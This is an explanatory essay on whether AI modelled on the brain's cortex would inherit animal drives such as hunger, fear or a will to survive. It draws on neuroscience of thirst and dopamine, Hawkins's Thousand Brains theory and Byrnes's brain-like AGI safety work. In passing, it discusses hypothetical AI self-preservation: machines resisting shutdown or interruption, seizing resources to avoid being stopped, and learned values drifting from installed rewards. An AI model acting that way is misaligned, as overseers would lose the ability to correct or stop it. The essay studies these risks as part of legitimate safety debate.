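# Do brain-inspired AI systems inherit animal drives?

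## What can be copied from a brain, and what a drive is

Engineers build brain-inspired artificial intelligence on principles found in nervous systems. The practice is as old as AI. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as a logical gate, and the convolutional networks that made computers good at recognising images follow the layered organisation of the visual cortex. Research that uses neuroscience to improve AI, and AI to explain brains, is now called NeuroAI. But brains evolved in animals that had to eat, drink, escape predators and raise young, and they produce hunger, fear, curiosity and attachment as well as learning. Researchers disagree about whether an engineer who copies the brain's methods of learning also gets some of its motives.

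Suppose a company models a warehouse robot's controller on the learning method of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It hopes the robot will learn with less electricity and fewer examples. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a frontier language model takes on the order of 50 gigawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. A brain therefore uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, one fourteen-thousandth of the electricity used to train the model. A child also learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples. The company doesn't need the robot to feel hunger or fear. Will the robot still come to want anything that an animal wants, such as food, safety, companionship or its own survival?

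### Architecture, learning rule and training signal

That depends on which part of the brain's design the company copied. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) divides that design into an architecture, a learning rule and a training signal. Richards and colleagues proposed this division for brains in 2019, and engineers already use it for artificial networks. The architecture is the set of units and the pattern of connections between them. The learning rule determines how the connections change with experience. The training signal determines what counts as an error or a success. It is also called the objective, loss function or cost function, or the reward function if the system learns from reward. The same network with the same learning rule can learn to spot tumours or cats, depending on the training signal.

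Brain-inspired work has mostly copied architecture and learning rules. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) lists what deep learning borrowed from the brain: neurons as units, non-linear responses and deep layered networks. Most of the advances Etter hopes to import next concern how errors reach the right synapses and change them. Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, argues in the magazine Asterisk that AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored training signals. Even temporal-difference learning, an AI method that closely parallels the firing of dopamine neurons, matches how a brain learns from reward but doesn't specify what the brain finds rewarding.

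Zador and colleagues, however, propose giving robots pressure and temperature sensors that trigger withdrawal reflexes, as an equivalent of pain. They also suggest that robots may need internal goals like those that make toddlers seek food and comfort. These would be deliberate additions, and the warehouse company has not made them. It copied the cortex's architecture and learning rule but wrote its own training signal, perhaps one point for each parcel placed on the right shelf.

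That doesn't settle the matter, because brains may not keep the three components in separate places. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesised that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between brain regions and over development. If some of those are part of the cortex's wiring, an engineer who copies the wiring copies them too.

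### What a drive is: the case of a thirsty rat

A rat has gone a day without water, and a bottle hangs at the end of the left arm of a maze. The rat's body keeps the concentration of dissolved particles in its blood, called osmolality, near a target level, or set point. This regulation is called homeostasis. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation* (2012), a study of monkeys, cites earlier experiments in which a rise of about 10 milliosmoles per kilogram was enough to trigger drinking.

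Thirst is an innate drive: a source of reward and punishment that the genome specifies. Many neuroscientists call the same thing a primary reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give it an exact form. They treat the body's condition H as a list of regulated quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point s₁, s₂ and so on. The strength of drive at any moment is the distance from the set points:

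D(H) = ( Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

If a drink or a meal changes the body by K, its reward is the fall in that distance:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The constants n and m shape the curve, and the theory fits animal behaviour best when n is larger than m and both exceed 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a rat that is 10 units short of water has a drive of 100. A drink that makes up 4 units lowers the drive to 36, so the reward is 64. The formula also produces satiety, since the same drink is worth only 16 to a rat that is 4 units short, and −16 to a rat already at its set point, because it overshoots. Needs compete as well. If the first rat is also 10 units short of food, its drink is worth about 35 instead of 64, because the food deficit still contributes to its drive.

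A rule like this, which rates how good or bad each situation is, is called a reward function. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward, usually takes this function as given. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the standard theory does not explain how a brain constructs reward.

The rat also needs to know where reward is to be had. A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward that a situation will lead to. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, set out the usual account of how such estimates form. At each step the learner computes a reward prediction error:

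δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the estimated value of a situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The learner then adds a small fraction of δ to V(now). When the rat first finds the bottle, r is large and V is zero, so the value of that spot goes up. On a later run, the last stretch of the arm leads to a spot that already has value, so δ is positive there before the rat drinks. Over repeated runs, value spreads back to the entrance of the maze. In recordings from monkeys and mice, the activity of dopamine neurons looks much like δ. The neurons fire at an unexpected reward, later fire at the cue that predicts it, and fall below their resting rate when the expected reward doesn't come.

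Finally, the rat may have an explicit goal, an outcome that it represents and plans to bring about, such as reaching the bottle in the left arm of a maze. Unlike the drive, which concerns the state of the blood, this goal concerns a place in the maze, and no genome could contain the maze. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) separated a fluid's taste from its later effect on the body and found that mice quickly learn to prefer one fluid over another solely because it rehydrates them. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk, the mice did not learn the preference.

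A change in the drive can also reverse how an animal values a learned cue, with no new learning. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes rats that learned to associate a lever with a disgusting taste as salty as the Dead Sea and were repelled by it. The first time the rats became salt-hungry, the lever immediately attracted them. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt pushed dopamine neuron activity below baseline in rats with enough sodium and produced large peaks in rats short of it.

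For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought of drives as unpleasant states that push an animal to act, with relief as the only reward. Berridge reviews the evidence against this view. Rats worked to turn on brain electrodes that also made them eat or drink, although on the older view more hunger or thirst should have been a punishment. Rats also don't drink more in a place where they have often been thirsty, but a cue for water makes thirsty rats search for it. On the newer view, thirst mainly makes water, and whatever predicts it, more valuable to the animal. Keramati and Gutkin keep the idea that reward reflects a shrinking deficit, but in their model the taste of food or water can stand in for the coming change in the body, which answers part of the objection.

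Innate and learned are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, let animals drink water that never reached the bloodstream. The animals' thirst neurons still went quiet for tens of minutes, but the effect faded with repeated sham drinking. Even in thirst, one of the most basic drives, the quick relief that follows a drink is therefore a learned prediction about the body.

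This scheme also has no single drive to survive. Etter remarks that a biological system's objective may only be survival, which fairly describes what evolution selects for, but an animal cannot learn from that objective. As Marblestone notes in Asterisk, a reward for survival or reproduction would arrive too late to teach anything, and evolution instead supplied more immediate rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration. On this account, an animal's "will to survive" is the combined effect of many narrower drives and what the animal has learned in order to satisfy them.

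### The parts of the brain involved

Knowing five parts of the brain and one kind of neuron, the dopamine neuron, is enough to follow the dispute. The cortex learns a model of the world and makes plans. The striatum, deep beneath the cortex, links situations to actions, and dopamine strengthens the links that lead to reward. The amygdala contributes to fear and other learned reactions to things that matter to the animal. The hypothalamus regulates the body's internal state. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and handles reflexes and basic life functions. Its upper part contains the neurons that send dopamine to the striatum, the amygdala and parts of the cortex.

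Grove and colleagues traced thirst through these parts in mice. Dehydration excites neurons in a small forebrain structure, and their activity increases the brain's response to water. The signal that water has arrived passes through the hypothalamus. About ten minutes after the mice began to drink, when the bottle had already been removed, 39 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons became more active. Silencing a group of hypothalamic neurons eliminated that response. An engineer who copies only the cortex copies the last stage of this pathway and leaves out the earlier ones.

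*The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) argues that vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions, and that these regions do not work independently. It therefore rejects the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's popular "triune brain" theory, in which evolution stacked an emotional mammalian brain on a reptilian one and a rational cortex on top of both. *A lamprey neural cell type atlas* (2023) supports the first point by comparing the brains of mice and lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage split from ours early. Many cell types and structures date back to a common ancestor more than about 500 million years ago, although some, such as those of the cerebellum, came later.

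The question about AI still makes sense without the theory. It requires only that some brain circuits learn their content within a lifetime while others supply rewards, and both kinds can be equally old. Steffen and colleagues' second point is a bigger problem, because circuits that only work together may be hard to copy separately.

### Three things that could carry over

Inheriting animal drives can mean three things. The most literal is inheriting particular drives, so that the machine finds food, warmth or company rewarding, or pain punishing, as an animal does.

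A brain-inspired system could instead inherit the dynamics of drives without their objects, such as food and water. Mineault and colleagues list ways in which the brain's rewards differ from those of ordinary reinforcement learning, where reward is a fixed function of the environment. The brain's rewards have many components, shrink as the need is met, and change over a lifetime. Water stops being rewarding at satiety but food never quite does, perhaps because the body can store fat but cannot store water well. Needs also compete. *Thirst interneurons that promote water seeking and limit feeding behavior in Drosophila* (2021) describes an example in flies. A robot with a set point for battery charge, which stops seeking the charger when full and postpones charging when it overheats, would have these dynamics without having an animal drive.

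At minimum, an AI system that copies the brain's way of learning from reward also needs a reward function. The formula for the prediction error doesn't specify what the reward, r, should be, so someone has to define it. For the warehouse robot, the reward is parcels on shelves. The robot would then pursue parcels without ever being thirsty, even though the learning machinery it copies evolved to pursue water.

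Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question, so both sides can be right about the same machine. Those who say a copied cortex wants nothing are usually thinking of hunger and fear, while critics who reply that it will want something are usually thinking of the slot.

### The main positions

Some hold that the cortex has no drives of its own, so a machine modeled on it would have none unless engineers added them. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work Marblestone presents in Asterisk, divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers it. He concludes that builders who copy only the learning part must choose its rewards themselves. Others doubt that the two parts can be separated. Steffen and colleagues, who write about brains and not about AI, find no purely cognitive or purely emotional circuits. Others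 would copy certain drives on purpose. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has pointed to the maternal instinct as a reason for optimism, and Mineault and colleagues suggest that a machine with saturating rewards would stop making paperclips before it had turned the world into them. Some expect machines to seek survival and resources whatever their design, because those help with almost any goal.

Four questions of fact divide them:

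- Does the cortex generate any rewards itself, or do all of them come from elsewhere in the brain?
- Does its way of learning still work when engineers detach it from the circuits that regulate a body?
- Does general intelligence require some particular drives, such as curiosity?
- Does a capable system with an arbitrary reward function come to protect itself anyway?

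## The view that a copied cortex has no drives of its own

Jeff Hawkins has made the best-known case that a machine modelled on the cortex would have only the drives its builders gave it. Hawkins co-founded Numenta, a company that applies neuroscience to machine intelligence. His theory of the cortex guides the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that builds software for AI and robotics. If he is right, the warehouse company need not worry about animal drives, because hunger, fear and the will to survive all come from parts of the brain that it left out.

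### Maps that want nothing

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared such a model to an architect's model of a house, which lets someone work out how far the garage is from the swimming pool before the house exists. Hawkins thinks the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, learns such models of everything a person knows about. It consists of about 150,000 columns, each roughly the size of a grain of rice. The columns learn their models separately and then vote on what the person is seeing or touching.

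Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), compares these models to maps. People can use a map to do good or harm, but "a map has no motivations on its own". In his account, wants come from the old brain, his term for everything except the neocortex. In a conversation he imagines between the two, the old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that there is food in two places, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live, and it attaches no value to either. At the word "tiger", the old brain releases chemicals that amount to an order not to cross the field.

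The argument depends on the neocortex working in much the same way throughout, since a specialised region might otherwise produce drives of its own. Hawkins points out that its circuits look alike in regions for vision, touch and language. It also expanded within a few million years, which gave evolution enough time to copy one circuit many times but probably not to invent many new ones. People can also program computers, which no ancestor evolved to do. He acknowledges that some regions have an extra type of cell, and in the interview he said that people are not born as blank slates and that language is in some sense built in. This means that similar circuitry can come with inherited content, although a built-in readiness for language isn't a motive.

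Hawkins thinks designers will have to add motivations to intelligent machines, because nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. He also expects designers to add safeguards, as carmakers add automatic braking. He considers a runaway machine improbable because it would have to accept its first instruction, ignore all later ones, and seize enough resources to prevent anyone from stopping it. The blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI* quotes Hawkins telling the podcaster Sam Harris that people who worry about AI confuse intelligence with the way humans have treated animals and each other. He expects something more like a smart computer, "unless we put some bad things in it".

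### Machines that never evolved

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reached a similar conclusion by considering evolution. In their 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator", they argue that people expect intelligent machines to seek power because intelligence and the drive for power went together in human ancestors. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals dominate others and so reproduce. But LeCun and Zador regard intelligence as an adaptation like horns or claws, which helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't determine what they are. Natural selection hardwired the goal of survival into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in their view its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

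LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete. LeCun and Zador infer that the pursuit of dominance correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence. The comparison is fair for dominance but less informative about survival, since elephants of both sexes avoid danger. They also do not discuss instrumental convergence, the thesis that a machine might protect itself as a means to another goal.

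No step in this reasoning involves the cortex, so it applies equally to a chess program and a machine modelled on a brain. This is a weakness in the second case, because a machine with no evolutionary history can still contain parts that evolved. If engineers reproduced an insect's entire nervous system in software, the software would not itself have evolved, but its wiring would include whatever reflexes natural selection had built into the insect.

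LeCun and Zador therefore give a reason to think that intelligence doesn't create a survival instinct. To show that AI copied from the brain wouldn't inherit one, they would need something like Hawkins's claim about where the instinct is located in the brain. Their later proposals are broadly consistent with the 2019 article, because the robot pain that Zador and colleagues suggest would be added deliberately, and LeCun proposes hardwiring objectives into machines.

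### An argument from emotion

A 2023 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* tries to supply the missing argument. It remarks that Hawkins has claimed, without fully arguing the point, that an isolated neocortex creates no goals. It derives the claim from two premises:

- Emotions originate outside the neocortex.
- The neocortex needs emotions to create goals, and to reach them.

The paper uses "basic emotion" broadly, to mean a demand on the brain to do the work of satisfying a bodily need, whether or not the person feels anything. Thirst would qualify, so "emotion" here means roughly the same as "drive".

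The paper treats it as well established that emotions originate below the cortex. It relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven basic emotional systems in mammals: seeking, lust, rage, fear, panic, care and play. Researchers can reproducibly trigger these emotions by stimulating sites deep in the brain, which suggests that circuits below the cortex hard-code them. The paper adds that mammals share these emotions although their cortices differ, and infers that the emotions evolved before the full neocortex. That inference is weaker, given how old the forerunners of the cortex are, but the evidence from stimulation doesn't depend on it.

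The paper claims only indirect support for the premise that the neocortex needs emotions, because nobody knows exactly where and how emotions arise below the cortex. Its main evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients whose brain damage had severely blunted their emotions. Their intellect was largely intact, but they made disastrous decisions and often could not decide at all. This is good evidence that people need emotion to choose well between options, but it doesn't show that the patients had no goals.

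The paper then describes virtual reality experiences that readers can try for themselves. A person on a simulated roller coaster means to enjoy the ride to the end, begins to feel sick, and tears off the goggles. Nausea has replaced the goal of finishing the ride with the goal of stopping it. Such cases indicate that an emotion can be enough to produce a goal. They don't show whether a goal can arise without any emotion, and the argument depends on that.

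The paper's argument is circular at this point. To show that goals require emotion, it tries to prove what it calls an equivalent statement, that a neocortex without emotions has no goals. But the two premises were meant to support that same conclusion. The paper's case for it is Hawkins's own description of the neocortex, in which columns learn models, the models are like maps, and maps have no goals. Without that description, the only support left is the evidence from Damasio's patients. The two-premise argument is therefore not much stronger than the analogy it was supposed to replace.

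### A tool with two permanent goals

The paper then proposes a machine that would take advantage of a goalless neocortex. Its artificial neocortex would consist of many interconnected copies of the cortical circuit, linked to sensors and movable parts. The machine would have no equivalent of the amygdala, the hypothalamus or anything else below the cortex. Designers would give it the permanent goals of learning about the world and answering users' questions. The paper calls this a tool AI, in contrast to an agent that sets its own goals.

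Separate mechanisms outside the artificial neocortex would implement both goals. Learning requires programmed curiosity, so one mechanism would detect novelty, perhaps by keeping counts of everything the machine had sensed and done. Another would make the machine abandon tasks on which its predictions weren't improving. A timer could make it give up on a question after a set period. When the machine had to choose between options and lacked information about the user's preference, it would ask, so that the user's emotions could guide the kind of choice that Damasio's patients could not make.

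Training would take years. Experts would teach each tool a single field, such as medicine or law, and retrain or terminate any tool that behaved badly. They would keep testing each tool after training, for example with malicious questions. People would check its answers before acting on them, and it would have no access to factories or transport. The paper argues that people could always turn the tool off, since it would have no goal of staying alive.

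The paper protects its claim about the neocortex by putting curiosity outside it, but the tool as a whole still has a permanent drive. The paper warns that agents with goals of their own will come to resist being turned off, because they can't achieve those goals once they are off. A curious tool likewise can't learn about the world once it is off. The paper answers that the curiosity mechanisms generate no subgoals, so the tool would never adopt staying on as a subgoal.

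The paper also concedes that a tool may learn undesirable "unintentional" goals from its teachers, and relies on supervision and repeated testing to catch them. It understates this concession, because if an emotionless neocortex can pick up a goal from a teacher, then emotion isn't the only way it can acquire goals.

### Nobody plans to run a cortex alone

Steve Byrnes accepts much of Hawkins's neuroscience and divides the brain in a similar way, into a learning part and a steering part. In a review of *A Thousand Brains*, he drops the distinction between old and new brains, which many neuroscientists reject, and puts the amygdala, the hippocampus and part of the basal ganglia (deep structures that include the striatum) in the learning part with the neocortex. He agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. But he thinks it follows that we can infer little about the machine's safety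 from whether the neocortex is safe, because the machine will have something else attached to it.

Byrnes uses Hawkins's Mars robots as an example. To make them build instead of lying in the sun, engineers need a component that does what the old brain does in the conversation about the tigers. Byrnes calls this component the Judge. The neocortex proposes plans, and the Judge rates them as good or bad. The Judge has to be fairly simple, because a Judge that understood the world would be another intelligent machine that needed its own motivation.

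Suppose the robots need a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that nobody packed. The Judge has no concept of a lubricant. It can rate plans for finding one only if value spreads back from the colony to the oxygen machine and then to the lubricant, as it spread from the water bottle to the entrance of the rat's maze. The robots thus come to value many things that no engineer listed.

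Byrnes thinks this could go wrong in two ways. The rule in the Judge may fail to capture what the engineers meant, as when it rewards a machine that runs a company only for a higher share price. Or the values that the system learns may drift away from the rule. To support the second possibility, he cites Hawkins's own book, which describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and recommends doing so. Byrnes argues that if a human neocortex can learn to work against the drives that trained it, an artificial one might do the same to the motives that its engineers installed.

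A defender of the *AI and Ethics* paper could reply that building a tool instead of a robot avoids all this. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about the same idea, a neocortex that learns only from prediction and has no reward, but he has become less so for several reasons. One is that people want robots and won't settle for oracles. Another is that prediction alone may not make a system competent. In his account, the neocortex keeps thoughts that predict well or lead to reward, and discards the rest. Prediction can't select between actions, because "I will move my arm" comes true whenever the thought moves the arm. It also can't teach a system how to think, for example when to break a problem into parts and when to give up on a dead end. Byrnes suspects that a system needs reward to learn such habits for hard questions, although he allows that it might get by without.

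That is a conjecture about how minds work, and no experiment has settled it. But the paper's own design gives it some support, since it includes a mechanism that monitors progress and abandons unpromising tasks. If the machine learned from that mechanism's signals which lines of thought to pursue, it would have a value function for its own thinking.

### Intermediate results and subgoals

The paper's safety case therefore depends on its claim that a neocortex can pursue a goal without setting subgoals, which it defines as things a system sets before reaching them. According to the paper, a neocortex thinks by moving from one location in a map to the next, using the information stored at each to choose the next step. The locations it visits are intermediate results that it didn't aim for in advance, like the doors someone passes while following a corridor to see where it leads.

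Some thinking does work like that, but much planning works backwards from a goal. A machine that has to make coffee may reason that coffee needs hot water, that hot water needs a full tank, and that the tank is empty. It then represents a full tank before there is one, and that representation determines what it does next. By the paper's definition, this is a subgoal. The paper notes that subgoals can be worked out backwards from a goal, but it does so when describing dangerous agents. A machine that only answers questions would reason the same way when it looked for a proof by asking what it would have to establish first.

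The distinction may still hold for how long subgoals last. The paper warns of subgoals that recur so often that they become permanent. A machine that erased its plan after every task would have none of these, but one that learned from experience which intermediate steps tend to lead to reward would keep them, since a value function stores that information. Engineers decide what the machine remembers between tasks, and the structure of the neocortex doesn't determine their choice.

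Hawkins's own colleagues have put subgoals into their design. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the project's white paper by Viviane Clay, Niels Leadholm and Hawkins, describes learning modules modelled on cortical columns. A module can output a goal state, a description of how some part of the world should be, and other modules can split it into smaller goal states. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ*, this should let the system carry out tasks of any complexity while each module has information only about its own objects.

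The project doesn't plan a separate model of the prefrontal cortex, where people probably select between goals, according to the *AI and Ethics* paper. In the forum discussion *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, the user markellingsen asked whether the resulting machines would be amoral. The team replied that cortical columns are strikingly similar everywhere. If so, any faithful copy of the neocortex would include the machinery for handling goals. The modules would have no ultimate goal of their own, but they would produce subgoals as soon as someone gave them one.

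### What the Thousand Brains Project has built

The project's first system, Monty, is much more modest. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tested it on recognising objects and working out their position and orientation. Monty moves a sensor over an object and builds a model from what the sensor detects at each location. The amount of computation it needed compared favourably with deep learning, and was far lower when it explored objects efficiently. Monty builds these models without any reward signal, which supports Hawkins's view that learning a map of the world doesn't require wanting anything from it. The FAQ cites the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in the 1940s as evidence that mammals are good at this kind of learning.

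Something still has to move Monty's sensor. In 2025 xiaowenhao, a newcomer to the project's forum, pointed out that the old brain provides motivation in Hawkins's theory and asked what provides it in Monty (*Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?*). Leadholm answered that each module currently has a simple internal "motivation" to recognise objects and learn about them. Engineers wrote it in as fixed rules, such as scanning an object systematically while learning it. Leadholm expects future versions to keep something similar as a module's default behaviour when nothing outside drives it.

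This gives the copied cortex itself a rudimentary curiosity, which the *AI and Ethics* paper said it would not have. It is still very different from an animal drive, because a scanning rule gives no reward and doesn't compete with other needs, and in most experiments the run ends once Monty has recognised the object. Even so, it suggests that "no drives of its own" is a safer claim about hunger and fear than about the urge to explore.

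Leadholm's answer also contains the defenders' best reply to Byrnes. In a future Monty, a module that models coffee machines might receive the goal state "brewed coffee is in the machine" from a higher module and pass smaller goal states down to others. This chain probably starts in structures such as the hypothalamus and basal ganglia in a brain, but Leadholm wrote that a human programmer might set the top goal in Monty. The attached component that worries Byrnes would then be a person with a particular request, and Monty would have no simple Judge whose ratings it had to learn to satisfy.

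One could add that a goal state is a condition that can be met, after which the machine has nothing left to pursue, whereas a system that maximises reward can always look for more. Goal states are also explicit, and the project has deliberately kept Monty easy to visualise and debug, so engineers might be able to see which goal states the modules are passing to each other and spot one that nobody intended.

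The reply doesn't explain where the request comes from. In Leadholm's own example, the coffee goal comes from a module that is trying to reduce the agent's mental fatigue, which is an animal-like need. A robot that works unsupervised for months on Mars would also need an ongoing source of goals, and a programmer who supplied one would face Byrnes's question of what to put in the Judge. Finite goals also leave some danger, since a machine can have reason to resist interruption until the coffee is made.

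Monty can't yet show who is right. When Leadholm wrote, the team was still working on arranging modules in a hierarchy, which the chain of goal states depends on, and on switching between policies. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists later steps such as models of objects composed of other objects. In the project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), a question session that December, the team still faced the question of how to extend the system to abstract thought and planning. In a companion talk, the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins said the goals for 2026 were to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities. The talk's outline has no item on motivation or risk.

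The FAQ allows for reinforcement learning in the long term, for fine, unconscious adjustments like those that keep a cyclist upright. It places this learning in the "sub-cortical" parts of the system. If the project adds those parts, someone will have to decide what to reward.

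## The view that copying leaves the builder to choose the reward function

Steve Byrnes thinks that any brain-like machine with general intelligence will need parts of that kind, and that its safety will depend largely on what they reward. Byrnes trained as a physicist and now studies brain algorithms and AI safety at Astera, which does its own brain-focused AI research. In 2022 he published a fifteen-part series on brain-like AGI, and he revised it in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do what people can do, such as found a company and run it for years without help. A brain-like AGI would learn and plan by methods similar in principle to the brain's.

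In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes says that the programmers of a brain-like AGI will have a "reward function slot" in their source code and can put anything they like in it. The copied algorithms won't make the machine hungry or fearful, but they won't make it kind either.

### One way of learning, many kinds of animal

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns, and a Steering Subsystem, which steers it. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. According to *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the second post in the series, the Learning Subsystem starts life with effectively random content, like an untrained artificial neural network, and its first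 outputs help the animal no more often than chance would. The genome specifies most of what the Steering Subsystem does.

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is weaker than the old idea of a blank slate. Genes still determine how the cortex learns, how its regions connect and how fast each one changes. Byrnes writes that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch, although he doesn't expect to find that many.

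An example that Byrnes calls oversimplified shows what he means by steering. In it, a young squirrel and a human child begin with similar learning machinery. When the squirrel buries a nut, its steering circuits send a reward, and the Learning Subsystem strengthens whatever led to it. The child gets no reward for burying nuts but does get one for gaining other people's esteem. Years later, the squirrel is good at storing food and the adult human is good at managing a reputation.

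The Steering Subsystem also controls some behaviour directly. A circuit in a mouse's brainstem detects expanding dark shapes overhead, which are often birds, and triggers another circuit that makes the mouse run away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably die before learning it. Byrnes thinks such reactions explain why the brain processes vision in both the cortex and the brainstem. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, its bird-detecting neurons will be in different places in different mice, so an innate escape circuit could not be wired to them. It can be wired to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, because the wiring there is fixed.

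Byrnes traces all motives to the Steering Subsystem, including those people are proud of, such as friendship and a love of justice. He thinks Hawkins is wrong to place the wish to understand the universe in the neocortex and leave only urges like hunger to the old brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games by planning with a learned model. If its programmers had set every reward to zero, it would have kept producing random outputs and would never have started to fight for justice. The example shows that this kind of algorithm needs a reward before it pursues anything, but it shows this about the cortex only if the cortex runs the same kind of algorithm.

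Adam Marblestone draws a lesson for AI research from this picture. As he recounts in Asterisk, DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program borrowed from the brain's replay of memories and from dopamine-based learning. By about 2020, many researchers had accepted what Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the "bitter lesson" that simple general methods with enough data and computing power beat hand-crafted designs, including brain-inspired ones. Marblestone thinks neuroscience still has surprises to offer about training signals, and calls this its "sweet lesson". Byrnes thinks these signals come from outside the cortex, whereas Marblestone's 2016 proposal left open whether some of them are built into the cortex itself. If Byrnes is right, engineers who copy only the cortex omit the part of the brain they could learn the most from.

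### How a fixed circuit can reward a learned idea

Evolution could plausibly hardwire a reward for burying nuts, but many human motives involve things that no gene could describe. Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. His shame suggests that his steering circuits have generated a negative reward, yet those circuits have no representation of a scientist or of admiration. His cortex does, but it formed these concepts during his lifetime, in neurons that evolution could not have specified in advance. This resembles what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols become connected to the things they stand for.

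Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors called Thought Assessors. He expects most of them to be in and around the striatum, within the Learning Subsystem. Each one receives signals from many neurons and learns to predict one output of the steering circuits, such as goosebumps, tears or flight from a predator. A very simple predictor of this kind would multiply each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and add up the results to get a prediction p. When the steering circuits produced their actual output s, it would correct each weight:

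wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(s − p)xᵢ

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Learning increases the influence of inputs that help predict the output and reduces the influence of the rest. If neurons that were active when a parent scolded the child are active again when an admired colleague frowns, the predictor will respond to the colleague too. Its output can then set off the old reaction, so the steering circuits never need to represent a scientist.

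Marblestone illustrates this with laughter. Byrnes believes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in a play fight, and researchers have found laughter circuits by tickling rats. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo, and each laugh trains a Thought Assessor on whatever the baby's cortex is representing at that moment. As the child's concepts grow more abstract, the Thought Assessor learns to respond to subtler mixtures of threat and safety, such as an awkward remark among friends. Adults who laugh nervously in a meeting are therefore using a circuit that evolved for play fights. Laughing also teaches the child to treat some situations as playful or friendly.

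One Thought Assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, much as the value function did for the rat in the maze. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds or thousands of others. His 2022 summary, *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished*, therefore compares brain-like AGI to a reinforcement learner whose value function has many dimensions instead of one. Marblestone finds some support for this in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. He acknowledges that the biology of Thought Assessors is not fully understood, and that testing the theory may require very large brain-mapping projects.

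Under this theory, an engineer who copies the Learning Subsystem gets the Thought Assessors, but what they learn to predict depends on the steering circuits the engineer supplies. The warehouse robot might have a fixed circuit that responds to collisions. A Thought Assessor could learn to predict that response from any information the robot has, and the robot might start to keep away from forklift drivers who are looking at their phones, although nobody programmed it to recognise drivers or phones. This behaviour would resemble learned fear, but its only innate basis would be the collision circuit.

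### Three classes of drive

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three classes. Only Class A contains drives he expects a machine to need to become generally intelligent, and his main candidate is curiosity. Researchers needed artificial curiosity to get learning programs through the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and Byrnes assumes that a machine that starts with no knowledge will need it too. But a curious machine might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and take no interest in people, so he thinks builders may also have to add a drive to attend to human activity, especially language. Newborn babies seem to have a similar drive to attend to faces, which the brainstem controls.

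Byrnes suspects that the machine needs these drives only early in training, before it has learned from experience that gathering information and looking into surprises help with its tasks. A machine that already knows a great deal about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, would keep doing both even if engineers switched off the innate reward for curiosity.

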